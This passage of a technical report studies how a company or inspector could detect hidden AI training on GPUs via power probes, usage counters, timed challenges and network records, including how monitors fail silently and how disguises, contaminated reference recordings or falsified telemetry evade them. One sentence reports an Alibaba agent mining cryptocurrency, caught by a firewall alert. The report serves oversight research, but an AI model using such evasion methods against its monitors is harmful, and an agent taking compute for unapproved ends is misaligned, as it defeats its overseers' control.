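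The margin was small, however. In the hidden run that most resembled approved work, the lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, while the upper end of Kimpson's statistical estimate of the threshold was 0.641. The hidden runs were not adjusted to fool this particular check, and they did not include the LoRA disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

An alarm means only that the chip's activity was unlike the recordings. The score does not distinguish training from other unapproved work, and Kimpson's check also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update. An investigator would still have to find out what had run.

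Some off-books use would match the recordings. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same signature whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. The current would probably look normal if an employee used an approved model on an approved server for a private purpose, or had approval to fine-tune a model and substituted different training data. A signature check can test what kind of computation a job performs, but the company needs other evidence, such as the prompts or data files, to check the job's purpose.

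### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson also tested what happens when the reference recording is incomplete or contaminated. Some faults make the check raise alarms on approved work, which reveals that something is wrong. Others make it miss hidden training without raising any alarm on approved work.

| Fault in the reference recording | Effect | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Idle and prefill missing from both parts | In alarm for 99.97% of approved idle time | Loud |
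| Idle missing from the fitted windows but present in the threshold set | Missed all 188 episodes | Silent |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold set | Missed the hidden run most like approved work | Silent |
| Training makes up about 7% of the fitted windows | Missed a full fine-tuning run | Silent |

The second fault can occur without dishonesty. Suppose a technician records only decode for the windows used to fit the forest, and a colleague later records both decode and idle for the threshold set. Because the forest was fitted without idle windows, it gives them very high scores. The threshold depends on the highest scores in its set, so these windows raise it. In Kimpson's test it rose from 0.629 to 0.786, which was higher than the score of any hidden second program.

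Contamination of the threshold set works the same way. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the windows in the set exceed, so once about 5 per cent of them contain training, the threshold falls among the scores of the training windows. In Kimpson's data, this took 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording. Training in the windows used to fit the forest has a different effect, because the forest then gives training low scores, as it does normal work.

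A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with positive controls, runs of known training that it should flag. After the second fault, the check flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so a single test run would have exposed the problem. With the contaminated threshold set, however, the check still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the hidden program that ran beside inference, so ordinary training was a poor control in that case. The company needs controls that resemble approved work as closely as the misuse it fears would, such as a small training job running beside a real inference service.

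### Recording approved work when an insider may interfere

Under a treaty, the operator could try to contaminate the reference recording while the inspector watches. The employee who maintains a company's servers may also prepare its recordings, which creates a similar risk. Someone with host access could leave an unapproved program running during a recording, and later checks would accept that program as normal.

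Kimpson's first remedy is to make the recordings under conditions in which nobody can train. A company team that has no role in running the cluster could install the software on a clean server, start the approved job from the reviewed code, and keep other users off the machine. The same team should hold the recordings and the threshold. The recordings also need protection because detailed power traces can reveal something about a secret model's design.

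Recordings from a clean server help only if they also match the same work on the servers the company wants to monitor. Kimpson recorded and monitored the same chip, so the experiment doesn't show how well a signature carries over to another chip of the same model. The company could test this by recording the same approved job on a sample of its GPUs. If the signatures differ too much, it will have to make a witnessed recording on each GPU, perhaps when it installs or repairs the server.

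Recording the reference on several days also matters. In a small exploratory test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On average, these flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days and 11 per cent of the remaining windows from the same run. The full reference, built from several sessions, flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows on the test day. Temperature or small differences in setup might explain the change between days, but Kimpson did not identify the cause.

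The company should also hold back some recordings of every approved workload and check that the monitor accepts them. This would reveal an accidental omission before the monitor goes into service. Kimpson could not do this for prefill, because the only prefill recording was among the fitted windows.

Someone who controls only the server's software can't tamper with the probe itself. A technician who replaces GPUs could disconnect it, so the company should treat a missing signal as an alarm and check for a matching repair ticket.

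### Alarms from 10,000 GPUs

If the rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours carried over unchanged to 10,000 GPUs, the company would face more than 1,100 alarms an hour, too many for any security team to investigate individually.

That rate is based on little data. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm occurred while it was idle. The check ran on less than half an hour of approved decode and raised no alarm, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. The true rate could also be far below one in 8.8 hours.

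Better data would be easy to collect once the probes were in place. To show with the same confidence that a cluster would average less than one false alarm a day, a company would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of approved work without any alarm. That would take 300 days with 100 probes, or three days with 10,000.

An employer can also wait longer than the three seconds Kimpson's check takes, because such a fast response has little benefit against a fine-tuning job that lasts six and a half hours. The employer could add up the time each chip spends in alarm and investigate only when the total becomes large. Allowing for statistical error, Kimpson's idle GPU spent at most about 0.1 per cent of the time in false alarm, which would come to about 23 seconds in six and a half hours. A hidden job of that length that kept the check in alarm for a tenth of its run would accumulate 39 minutes.

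The company could also require alarms on several GPUs at once, since the secret job in the example uses 64. If false alarms on different chips were independent, and the company acted only when two GPUs in the same eight-GPU server raised alarms within ten seconds of each other, the 1,100 alarms an hour would fall to two or three. But the false alarms might not be independent. All five decode windows that Kimpson's check wrongly flagged came at the start of a run, and an approved job that starts on eight GPUs could disturb all eight signals together. The scheduler's log would help identify such cases, provided the company did not ignore everything that happens when a job starts. Requiring alarms on several GPUs would also miss a job that used only one.

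Storing the raw signal would also be a burden. At Kimpson's sampling rate of about 200,000 readings a second, at two bytes each, one GPU produces about 35 gigabytes a day and 10,000 GPUs produce about 345 terabytes. A small computer beside each rack could calculate the 25 features and discard most of the rest, but it would have to be outside the control of the people who administer the servers.

### Could a laboratory record all its approved work?

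Kimpson's approved work was one small model on one GPU. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors would need a new recording whenever an operator introduced a workload with a new signature. A research laboratory could introduce such workloads many times a day. Scher and Thiergart also do not settle how different two jobs must be to count as separate workloads.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 GPUs between them, ran about 684,000 GPU jobs in six months of 2023, or roughly 155 an hour. The median job lasted two minutes, and about 40 per cent of jobs failed. It would make no sense to spend several days making a reference recording for a job that runs once for two minutes. University clusters run an even more varied mix of jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* reports 7,399 jobs from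 150 users in ten days, in fields from chemistry to sociology.

Most of the computing time, however, goes into a few large jobs. In one of the Shanghai clusters, pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model) made up 3.2 per cent of jobs but 94 per cent of GPU time. *SAKURAONE* found a similar pattern in a single Japanese project. Jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3 per cent of the total and took 73.3 per cent of GPU time, while single-server jobs were 76.9 per cent and took 1.8 per cent. A company could therefore cover most of its GPU-hours with a short list of recordings.

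A lone employee's secret job would probably fall within the remainder. In the 10,000-GPU cluster of the earlier example, 1.8 per cent of a month's capacity is about 130,000 GPU-hours, enough for some 310 secret fine-tuning jobs. The employee in that example booked the secret job as model testing. Tests were 92.9 per cent of all jobs in the Shanghai cluster just mentioned, so a false entry of that kind would have been listed among many real tests.

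The list of recordings would also go out of date. The Japanese project moved from large training runs to medium-sized fine-tuning jobs within about two months. Even one type of job can have several signatures. In Shanghai, a test of a model's programming ability spent 29.5 per cent of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19 per cent running the programs the model had written. The GPU was idle during both stages.

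Breaking jobs into shorter segments may help. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShadowScope* that a single recording of a whole GPU program is fragile, because scheduling and interference from other programs stretch and shift its phases. They instead store a reference for each short segment and have the program emit a marker between segments, which the checking software uses to select the right reference. They tested this with performance counters, not a current probe, and against attacks that corrupt a running program. A laboratory could try to build references for new jobs from a library of common segments, such as loading a model, prefill, decode and a training step. Someone who controlled the program might also control its markers, so the company would have to check the markers against the approved code.

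A shared library creates another problem for AI developers, because many of their approved jobs are training jobs, and a single reference covering all approved work would have to include them. Including training in the reference was one of the faults that made the check miss hidden training in Kimpson's experiment. The check also had no information about which approved workload should have been running at a given time, so it would have accepted decode on a chip that was supposed to be idle.

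The company can address both problems by using the job ledger to choose the reference. If the ledger lists a GPU as serving a particular model, the check should compare the GPU's current only with recordings of that service. Training would then stand out even though the company allows it elsewhere. Nobody has tested this approach, which would require a separate threshold for each workload and probably more recordings than Kimpson's pooled method.

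For now, the method seems best suited to servers that do the same work for weeks, such as those that run a released model for customers. A company could reserve these servers for recorded workloads and treat everything else on them as unapproved. Servers where researchers test new code, or where AI agents write and run their own programs, may have no earlier recording to compare with.

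## Usage counters reported by the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs measure their own activity, so a company can monitor all of its NVIDIA GPUs without fitting a probe to each one. Software on the server can read these counters every second with almost no overhead. The counters give a better estimate of operations than a power meter does, and they can usually separate training from other work. But someone with host access may be able to falsify the readings.

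### What the counters measure

The best-known counter, GPU utilisation, shows whether a chip is in use but not how much computing it does. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page of the NVML documentation, defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. An H100 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and a kernel that keeps only one of them busy throughout the sample period still produces a reading of 100 per cent.

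NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, reads more informative counters. The table draws mainly on the definitions in NVIDIA's *Profiling*.

| Counter | What it measures | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any kernel was running | How much of the chip the kernel used |
| SM activity | Share of time in which an SM had work assigned, averaged over all SMs | Whether the SMs were calculating or waiting for memory |
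| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits were active | The number format, or work done on other circuits |
| Memory used | Memory that programs have reserved | Whether those programs are doing anything |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | What the data was |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second at the moment of reading | The speed between readings |
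| Link traffic | Bytes per second to other GPUs (over NVLink) or to the rest of the server (over PCIe) | Whether the data moved steadily or in bursts |

Most of these values are averages, so different patterns of activity can produce the same reading. Tensor activity of 20 per cent could mean that a fifth of the SMs worked all the time, or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. DCGM takes one reading a second by default and can take at most ten.

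If the job ledger lists a chip as empty, the simplest counters, such as memory in use, are enough to detect an unapproved job. A private copy of a model waiting for prompts would occupy memory even when every activity counter was at zero. NVML can also report utilisation for each process ID, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which would help a company check whether a program belongs to the approved job. But the operating system assigns those IDs, so this check is only as reliable as the server's own records.

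### Estimating operations from the counters

Tensor activity is the most useful counter for reconciling operations. Language models do nearly all their arithmetic as matrix multiplication, which runs on circuits called tensor cores. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA staff, combined tensor activity with clock speed to estimate how close a GPU comes to its peak speed:

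share of peak speed = tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in 40 per cent of cycles, and its clock runs at 1,464 megahertz out of a maximum of 1,830. The chip is then working at 32 per cent of its peak. Its peak in 16-bit formats is 989 trillion operations per second, so it performs about 316 trillion per second.

An auditor still needs to know the number format. The H100's peak throughput is twice as high in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, so the same counter readings would correspond to twice as many operations. Across the three H100 formats in the study, not knowing the format could cause an error of up to a factor of four. That is much smaller than the factor of almost 25 that Kimpson and colleagues found when they knew only a chip's power draw.

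In tests on matrix multiplications of known size, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure at least 95 per cent of the time, after correcting for padding, the extra operations a chip performs when a matrix doesn't fill its fixed-size blocks. The match was worse for real jobs. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the counters and the training software's own figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, a large gap given that the average job ran at only about 25 per cent of peak. In the earlier example, the secret fine-tuning job added about 4 per cent to the work of the approved job that hid it, which is too little to distinguish from the normal disagreement between the two figures.

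Part of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54 per cent of peak because it had overcounted the operations in an unusual model design by a factor of about three. The counters showed 26 per cent. Once engineers corrected the formula, the reported figure fell to 18 per cent, and the job then appeared to have done more work than was declared. The counters include padding and repeated operations, which the declared figure leaves out, so an auditor comparing the two would have found 28 per cent of the operations unexplained even though nobody had hidden anything.

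The two measures agree better when averaged over longer periods. During a month of training on 6,144 GPUs, Pedersen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 from moment to moment, but 0.98 when they averaged each measure over a whole job. The method therefore suits a company that wants to check whole jobs against a ledger. It misses work that does not use the tensor cores, probably including most cryptocurrency mining, so the company should also record SM activity.

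### How accurate the power reading is

NVIDIA's GPUs also report their own power draw, but some measure it only part of the time. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the A100's reading, and the H100's "instant" reading, covered only 25 milliseconds of every 100. The chip could draw a very different amount of power in the other 75 milliseconds without affecting the reading.

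The sensor measures power only part of the time, so errors are largest when the work repeats in step with it. On an A100 whose load rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, energy estimates varied with a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor measured. Adding short delays between repetitions reduced the standard deviation to below 5 per cent. In a job that lasts for hours, the work would usually drift in and out of step with the sensor, so most of this error should cancel.

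The sensor also has a steady error. Yang and colleagues checked the power readings of about 20 GPUs against an external meter and found that most were accurate to within about 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. NVIDIA had claimed accuracy to within 5 watts, though *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) attributes a figure of 5 per cent to NVIDIA's documentation. In Yang's tests, each chip's error was almost perfectly proportional to its power draw but differed from chip to chip, which is another reason to keep a separate baseline for each GPU.

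The choice of power reading also determines whether a training run's rhythm is visible. The H100's default reading is an average over one second, which would erase a pattern that repeats every second. The instant reading refreshes about ten times a second and should preserve it. According to *PowerSensor3*, NVIDIA added the instant reading in a 2023 driver update.

A company can measure total energy with a separate counter that adds up consumption inside the chip. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used this counter because one-second averages blur short phases of work. Data-centre GPUs generally have it, but many consumer models do not.

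### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary counters are enough to identify training when someone tries to disguise it. They read nine NVML counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory activity, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. More detailed tools exist, but one profiler the paper cites adds at least 1,200 per cent to a program's running time.

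They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (including 421 disguised runs), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Software cut the recordings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 features of each, and passed them to a random forest, the same kind of classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp used on current readings.

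The features had to describe changes over time because the amount of activity alone was ambiguous. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training.

The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. When the recordings contained no disguised workloads, it was at least 99 per cent accurate on each GPU model after learning from only the other eight.

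A false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent is high for a large cluster. If 10,000 GPUs were all doing approved work other than training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them in each window. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so the classifier would raise more than 73,000 false flags an hour. If 64 of the GPUs were instead running the secret fine-tuning job, each window would contain about 63 correct flags and 304 false ones.

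As with the current probe, the company could ignore flags that don't persist. But if the classifier consistently mistook one inference service for training, every GPU running that service would stay flagged. The company could look up the service in its ledger, confirm what it was doing, and add recordings of it to the classifier's training data. The actual rate would depend on the company's mix of work. The study did not include inference services with many simultaneous users.

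### Five rounds of attack and defence

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier resisted evasion by alternately inventing disguises and retraining it. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. In a harder test, they left one kind of disguise out of the training data and checked whether the classifier still detected it. Each range in the table runs from the result for the hardest disguise to the result for the easiest.

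| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining without that disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered levels of GPU activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use, or imitation of non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
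| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The defender did best against training on several GPUs, probably because the chips have to exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic over NVLink, the connection between the GPUs. None of their nine counters measures that traffic directly, so the classifier must have detected its side effects. These tests used at most eight GPUs in one server.

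The 43 per cent figure is for LoRA fine-tuning mixed with a large amount of inference, much the same combination that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe to detect. This weakness is worrying because a lone employee could easily run such a job. The figure is also an average of only three variants, so the true detection rate is uncertain.

The signal fails here because the weight updates are small and most of the activity really is inference. To address this, Rahman and Tajdari added features that describe how memory fills up when a job begins, and collected more recordings of ordinary inference. A company should also keep the classifier and its threshold away from the people it monitors, because the attacker in the fifth round could study how the classifier worked.

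All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard programming framework. An employee who can write custom GPU kernels might find others. Like the probe classifiers, this classifier detects only whether a GPU is being used for training, so the company would still need to check the result against the ledger.

### Who can falsify the readings

Rahman and Tajdari considered cheating by cloud customers, who control only the programs they run, and by hardware operators, who control the whole server. The company can use the counters as they are against an employee without host access, who resembles the customer. An employee with host access is closer to the operator, against whom the published detection rates apply only if the counter readings are genuine.

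Software with enough privileges can stop the readings, change them, or substitute old readings from a legitimate job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require three protections. The table compares them with Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free monitoring service for owners and users of its data-centre GPUs.

| Protection | What it prevents | What Fleet Intelligence offers |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters | False values entering before anyone signs the data | None described; a program on the server collects the readings |
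| Signed and fresh telemetry | Altered readings, or old ones sent again | Signed evidence about firmware and configuration; no signing of usage readings described |
| Verified monitoring software | A replacement program that labels everything as permitted | Public source code; the signed check covers the GPU, not the monitoring program |

A valid signature doesn't prove that a reading is current, because an old reading can have one too. The usual solution is for the collector to send a random number with each request and require the GPU to include that number in its signed reply. A reply saved from an earlier request would contain the wrong number.

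Fleet Intelligence therefore provides only part of what is needed. Its program sends usage data to NVIDIA's cloud, which makes it harder for an administrator to change old records on the server, but false readings could enter the data before it is sent. The signed checks run daily or on demand, and only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. They can show that a GPU had the expected firmware when checked, but not how busy it was. The section after next covers how such checks work and whether they can extend to the monitoring program.

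According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the settings in Fleet Intelligence let users mute an alert across the whole fleet, revoke the tokens that enrol servers, and change how long the service keeps data (365 days by default). A company should give these rights to people who do not administer the servers.

Until GPUs sign their usage readings, a company can check the reported power against an off-chip meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this on one desktop computer, using a smart plug and 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the GPU's reported power plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. A GPU that reported an idle 100 watts while drawing 700 would have been obvious. A server with eight GPUs has more fans and processors, so the company would need to measure the typical error on that server.

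The plug also detected extra power use that the GPU counters had missed. Several disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, so the machine, excluding the GPU, drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. But a wall meter can confirm only the power reading, not the reported memory use or tensor activity.

### Missing readings

A company should record a missing reading as unknown, not as zero, because a zero would make a broken counter look like an idle chip. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the energy used in training, follows this rule by recording an explicit blank when a measurement fails. It also notes how the software obtained each energy figure.

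The difference between a zero and a blank reading matters because NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM, can produce either for innocent reasons. DCGM sometimes returns zeros when a user requests several counters at high frequency and the chip cannot read them all together. It returns blanks when an engineer pauses it to use a more detailed profiling tool, and the pause affects every GPU on the server. The company should therefore log each pause in the ledger, as it does maintenance.

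Hardware faults also cause gaps in the readings. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines failures at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, including five incidents with complete data in which a server lost contact with its GPUs. In all five, some or all of the GPU readings disappeared at about the time of the failure, with little or no warning in the earlier readings. Because real faults often look like this, a company that treated every gap as misconduct would often accuse its technicians wrongly.

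Ignoring gaps in the counter readings would be just as unwise. If 0.1 per cent of readings from the 10,000-GPU cluster were missing, 7,200 GPU-hours a month would be unobserved, enough for 17 secret fine-tuning jobs. The company should add these hours to the residual until it can account for them using another record.

Bidollahkhani and colleagues could compare several records, including scheduler logs of when a server went out of service and results from a health check that tested the GPUs every 30 minutes. But in one case, the health check detected the fault many hours after the readings disappeared. The team had complete telemetry for only 15 of the 69 GPU incidents in its catalogue, so a company that wants to investigate gaps later has to preserve the surrounding records now.

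An employer could sort gaps in the readings by whether the other evidence fits a fault. If a GPU has failed, the scheduler should soon stop assigning it work, someone should file a repair ticket, and the rack meter should not show the power draw of a busy chip. A server that sends no readings while its power stays high deserves immediate attention. So does one that repeatedly stops reporting and recovers without a repair, although a loose connection could cause the same pattern.

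### Challenges that need no trusted counter

Another approach ignores the counters and times the GPU on a task. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assumed in their hardest case that neither the server nor the GPU was trustworthy. An outside computer, the challenger, sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else.

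Three kinds of timed puzzle have been tested on NVIDIA T4 or H100 GPUs. In the first, the GPU tries random inputs until a function gives a small enough result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, but individual times vary widely by luck, so the challenger needs many samples. The second consists of steps that the GPU must perform in order, which makes the time more predictable. The third uses large matrix multiplications, so it competes directly with AI work for the tensor cores. In the tests, language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

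These puzzles have to run continuously, which uses power and slows approved work. The researchers therefore designed a memory test that runs only at random moments. The challenger first fills most of the GPU's memory with random data. Later it sends a new random number and asks for a result that depends on both that number and the stored data. If someone has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower link:

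extra delay ≈ amount of data moved ÷ speed of the link

In a test on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory instead of the chip's, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the test data, so some of the data moved out of the chip's memory, causing a detectable delay. The test used little extra power and barely slowed other work.

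Its main drawback is the memory it occupies. An AI developer could not reserve 60 gigabytes on GPUs that need the space for approved models, but it could do so on chips that the ledger lists as empty. That would still leave about 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so a private copy might fit without disturbing the data. The developer would have to fill nearly all the memory to rule this out.

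The answers also don't identify the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues propose a check that uses small rounding differences to tell GPU models apart, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. In a cluster of identical chips, a free GPU might therefore answer for a busy one. Challenging all the supposedly empty GPUs at once would make this harder, because each would need its own memory and time to respond.

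Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds and measured no false-alarm rates. An employer would have to do both on its own network, where ordinary congestion could also delay an answer. The employer would probably face a weaker opponent than the study assumes, because NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware and an employee who controls a server is unlikely to be able to replace it. The challenger would still have to run on a machine the employee doesn't control.

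## Network and storage traffic

Training a model across several servers produces far more network traffic than answering prompts does. Much of this traffic passes through switches and storage servers, which a host administrator may not control, so the company can learn something about a server's activity without trusting what that server reports. The main weakness of this evidence is that a job confined to one server may send almost nothing over the network.

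### What each kind of work sends

The largest flows in multi-server training usually come from keeping copies of the model identical. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy and processes different data. After each step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, the corrections they have calculated for every weight. The volume of each exchange is therefore proportional to the size of the model.

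Engineers also have to divide models that are too large for one GPU. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results along the chain. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among GPUs, and it produces so much traffic that engineers usually keep it inside one server. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that gradient exchange put more traffic on the data-centre network than pipeline transfers did, by a factor of 7.5 for a Llama 3 model and 29.4 for GPT-3.

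The traffic follows the same regular cycle as the power draw. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured this cycle for a 145-billion-parameter model. Its method can also use the model's design and how engineers divided it to predict which GPUs will exchange data and how much. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial, works through a similar derivation from raw text to network traffic. A company could use such calculations to forecast an approved job's traffic, provided its job ledger records how the job divides the model.

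Inference sends smaller messages than training. Devices that share a model exchange partial results at every layer, and *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts these small, urgent messages with bulk gradient transfers. Some models route each token to specialised sub-networks on different GPUs, which moves a few megabytes per operation, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). Many such operations can add up to a lot of data, so the size and timing of individual transfers may be more informative than the total volume.

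Jobs also exchange data with storage. They load a model at the start, and training jobs also read a dataset and periodically write checkpoints, which are saved copies of their progress that let them resume after a crash. Text takes up little space, so the billion tokens in the earlier example of a secret fine-tuning job would occupy about 2 GB.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the model in that example has 100 billion weights in total, and its gradients use 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight:

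100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB per exchange

If the employee divides the 64 GPUs into two groups, each with its own copy of the model, each group sends and receives at least 200 GB per step. With a million tokens per step, the job takes 1,000 steps, about one every 23 seconds. Each group would send about 200 terabytes (TB) in six and a half hours, an average of 8.5 GB per second.

The finished weights take up another 200 GB. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also includes the running averages that guide each update. It commonly takes 14 bytes per weight in total, or 1.4 TB for this model. Traffic bursts of that size would be obvious on servers that the ledger lists as empty.

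LoRA fine-tuning produces much less traffic to detect. If its added weights amount to 1 per cent of the model, each exchange falls to 2 GB, as does the finished file.

### Which records a host administrator controls

| Source of the record | What it can show | What it misses | Does a host administrator control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Programs, files and connections | Anything the administrator hides | Yes |
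| Network card | Bytes and packets through each port | Traffic between GPUs inside the server | Usually, through the server's software or the card's firmware |
| Switch | Sender, receiver, size and time of each flow | Traffic that never leaves the server | No, unless the same person runs the network |
| Storage server | Files read and written, and by which machine or account | Files on the server's own drives | No, but the administrator may be able to use a colleague's account |
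| Separate network tap | A copy of the traffic on one link | Links without a tap | No, unless they can reach the tap |

Some clusters separate traffic by type, which makes these records easier to interpret. Each server in *SAKURAONE* has eight fast ports for exchanges between GPUs, two for storage and a slower one for management, so the port helps distinguish a gradient exchange from a checkpoint. Alibaba discovered that its agent was mining cryptocurrency through a firewall alert, which also came from outside the server's own software.

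### Finding jobs in switch records

Few published studies identify AI jobs from data-centre network records. The most relevant is *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud. It describes a way to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform whose customers kept the details of their work private. The switches copied parts of packets to a separate server, which gave the team the time, endpoints, size and duration of each flow.

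Their software first groups GPUs that communicate with each other. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because the switches don't record traffic on the links between GPUs inside a server. It found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs using one minute of records, and the team checked the result with the users.

Next, the software works out how each job divides its model. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs have a constant size within a step, while gradient exchanges break into flows of varying sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the software classified every communicating pair correctly from one minute of records. It also reconstructed the timeline of another 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3 per cent of the training software's records.

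A company could compare these groups with its ledger. A group on supposedly empty servers suggests a job missing from the ledger, and a group that extends beyond its approved servers or end time suggests an overrun. Switch records might also show that a job was falsely described. For example, if 64 GPUs booked for model testing exchange 200 GB every 23 seconds, they are probably training.

Nobody seems to have tested this use. The customers in the study were not trying to hide, and because the platform was for training, the results include no false-alarm rate for telling training from inference. The method would also have trouble detecting a second program inside an approved job, because the merging step combines programs that use the same servers into one job. The company could skip that step and check whether the connections between individual GPUs fit the approved job's layout.

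### Copying the traffic with a tap

Flow records describe traffic but not its contents. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would record random samples of the data itself, including the kernels that GPUs run. Trusted computers would re-run some of these kernels and check whether the samples fit the declared work. Investigators could predict the traffic from the declared code or reconstruct the code from the traffic. Confirming that a cluster ran only the declared code remains unsolved.

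A tap on an individual chip's connections would capture the most information, but those links carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary. Links between servers carry about 100 GB per second and are easier to tap, but a tap there would capture less. Even at that rate, storing everything would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a network tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. The tap would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for everything entering or leaving. The operator would keep the data and produce it when an auditor asked. The design still needs testing in hardware. It targets the removal of results, since a tap at the boundary cannot prevent hidden work inside.

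If a fraction p of records is false and an auditor checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The secret fine-tuning job used only 0.006 per cent of the cluster's monthly GPU-hours. If it produced the same share of the records, an auditor would need to check about 52,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. An employer could reduce the number of checks by focusing on servers whose traffic doesn't match the ledger.

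Encryption hides the contents of traffic but usually leaves its size, timing and endpoints visible. Jiang and colleagues' method does not use the contents, so it should still work on encrypted traffic. Two other papers studied a different setting, in which separate devices train a shared model over wireless links. *FLARE* (2025) inferred the model's general design from packet patterns on Wi-Fi, but *FLINT* (2026), which used 5G signals, found that coarse traffic statistics could not distinguish modern model families. Flow records may therefore show that an employee trained a model without showing what kind.

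An auditor can read the contents only with the encryption keys or a tap where the traffic is already decrypted, and Cankaya and colleagues consider both. The company owns the network and can insist on either, but an employee with host access might withhold the keys to an unapproved connection. The company could issue keys from a separate server and treat any traffic it cannot decrypt as unexplained.

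### Limiting the links

Scher and Thiergart propose making large training runs impractical by restricting the links between groups of GPUs. GPUs within a group could still communicate quickly. The reasoning rests on a simple limit:

time for one exchange ≥ data to exchange ÷ speed of the link

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly with 128 GPUs per copy of the model. The gradients come to about 810 GB and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each group of 128 GPUs would have to send about 131 GB per second. A group of the same size answering text prompts would need only about 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

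Developers can train with much less communication if they have to. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that a cheat exchanges gradients 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold, which leaves about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB per second). At that rate, each exchange would take 18 hours, making training about 100 times slower. They also consider a run that divides the model's layers among 128 groups, and estimate that it would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's training did, even after a 100-fold allowance for compression and similar improvements.

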